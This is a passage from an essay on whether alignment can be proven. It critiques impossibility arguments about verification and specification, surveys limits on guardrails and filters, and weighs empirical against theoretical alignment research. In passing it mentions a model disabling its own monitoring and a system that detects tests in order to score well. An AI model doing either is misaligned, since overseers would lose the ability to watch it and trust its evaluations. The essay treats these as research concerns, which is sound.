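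The second premise is the weak point when systems are built to be checkable. No program can decide for every possible program whether it sorts lists correctly, but programmers routinely prove that particular sorting programs do. In 2009 a team in Australia completed a correctness proof for seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code that its developers had designed with the proof in mind. The general knapsack problem is hard, but that did not protect the knapsack cipher, whose keys were made in a special way. Similarly, networks made in a special way may be checkable even if arbitrary networks are hard to check.

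Agarwal's second theorem also has three premises:

1. Alignment concerns inputs beyond any finite set of tests, so an aligned and a misaligned system can agree on all the tests.
2. A fast procedure can run only finitely many tests.
3. Two systems that give the same results on the tests receive the same verdict.

In Agarwal's example, a system has a threshold between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 for any input above it. The system counts as aligned if its threshold is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 respond differently only to inputs between those numbers, so tests on other inputs cannot tell them apart. With $n$ tests, a sound procedure can be forced to reject aligned systems whose thresholds fill an interval of length at least $1/(2(n+1))$, or 0.05 for nine tests.

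But the third premise assumes that the procedure never examines the system's internals. A program that reads the threshold and compares it with 0.05 is always right and takes almost no time. Agarwal defines a verification procedure as one that receives the system as input, so the definition allows such a program. The theorem therefore limits testing from outside but not inspection of the parameters, which ARC and the guaranteed safe AI programme both rely on.

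Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, aims at the specification instead. Let $H(O)$ be the uncertainty about whether something is truly harmful, and $I(O;I)$ the amount by which the specification reduces it. Young's premises are that harm is external to the specification, and that anything external contains information the specification lacks. It follows that

$$I(O;I) < H(O),$$

so no specification of harm is complete.

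The second premise assumes the conclusion, and it is false in general. If someone records a fair coin toss in a notebook, the toss is external to the notebook and has one bit of uncertainty, and the notebook removes all of it. Young's stronger point is that people disagree about harm. In one of his cases, a hospital can treat either five patients with moderate injuries or one with severe injuries, and reasonable people differ on which choice minimises harm, so no formula can match all of their judgments.

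That is a good reason not to wait for a complete definition of harm, but one kind of failure might still have an exact definition. Semantic security also leaves out some things that can go wrong with a message, such as tampering.

Two further results concern defences outside the model. NIST describes a proof that no fixed set of guardrails withstands every adaptive attack. The proof is based on the logic Kurt Gödel used for his incompleteness theorems, and NIST uses it to argue for continuous monitoring and updating. In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), Ball, Gluch, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a filter that uses much less computation than the model it protects cannot catch every harmful prompt for every model.

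None of these arguments rules out a capable system built to be checkable, but nobody has built one. The known examples of verified software and networks are far simpler than a language model.

### Whether the mathematics is needed

Goldwasser told Quanta Magazine, in *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025), that she does not know what the usual goal of "aligning with human values" means, since "human values seem to be a moving target." Her objection is weaker against a definition that refers to a particular failure, such as a model disabling its own monitoring, rather than to values, although someone would still have to define that failure.

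Other researchers expect to manage without a general theory. Anthropic has tested AI agents as alignment researchers on ten kinds of failure. For deception, the agents' best method improved scores on safety benchmarks without reducing the model's capability, and it did better than ideas from experienced researchers. It also held up in an audit with multi-turn conversations and worked on a model 4.5 times as large. Safety cases combine such evidence into an argument about one system in one setting. The UK AI Security Institute has sketched one based on debate. Carlsmith does not ask for methods that remain safe at every level of capability, because the first safe superintelligent systems could help with the next ones.

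This approach has the advantage of applying to existing systems. Aaronson says that recent progress in alignment has been almost entirely empirical, and that after several years he still has no systematic account of what theorists can contribute. He worries that methods supported only by experiments may fail on a much more capable system. Better benchmark scores do not rule this out, because a system that detects tests could also score well.

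Funders are nevertheless paying for theory. Aaronson has a three-year grant from the foundation Coefficient Giving for a group at the University of Texas at Austin, and has advertised two-year fellowships starting in autumn 2026. He is also looking for well-posed problems. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which opened in July 2025 with £15 million, invited proposals in complexity theory and learning theory.

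AI systems might also supply some of the missing mathematics. Anthropic suggests that leading AI companies may eventually let AI agents automate alignment research. Agents that could prove new theorems would be useful for ARC's programme, which produces many separate, precisely stated problems, such as extending the theorem on random networks to other architectures. Winer already wants to hand these problems out to academics in different fields. Finding the right definition is a different task. Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions, but not that the definitions express what people need. Goldwasser and Micali's 1984 theorem was correct, but Sloan still had to change the definitions two years later. If an AI system proposed a definition of alignment, people would have to judge whether it was the right one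 before they had a proven reason to trust the system.
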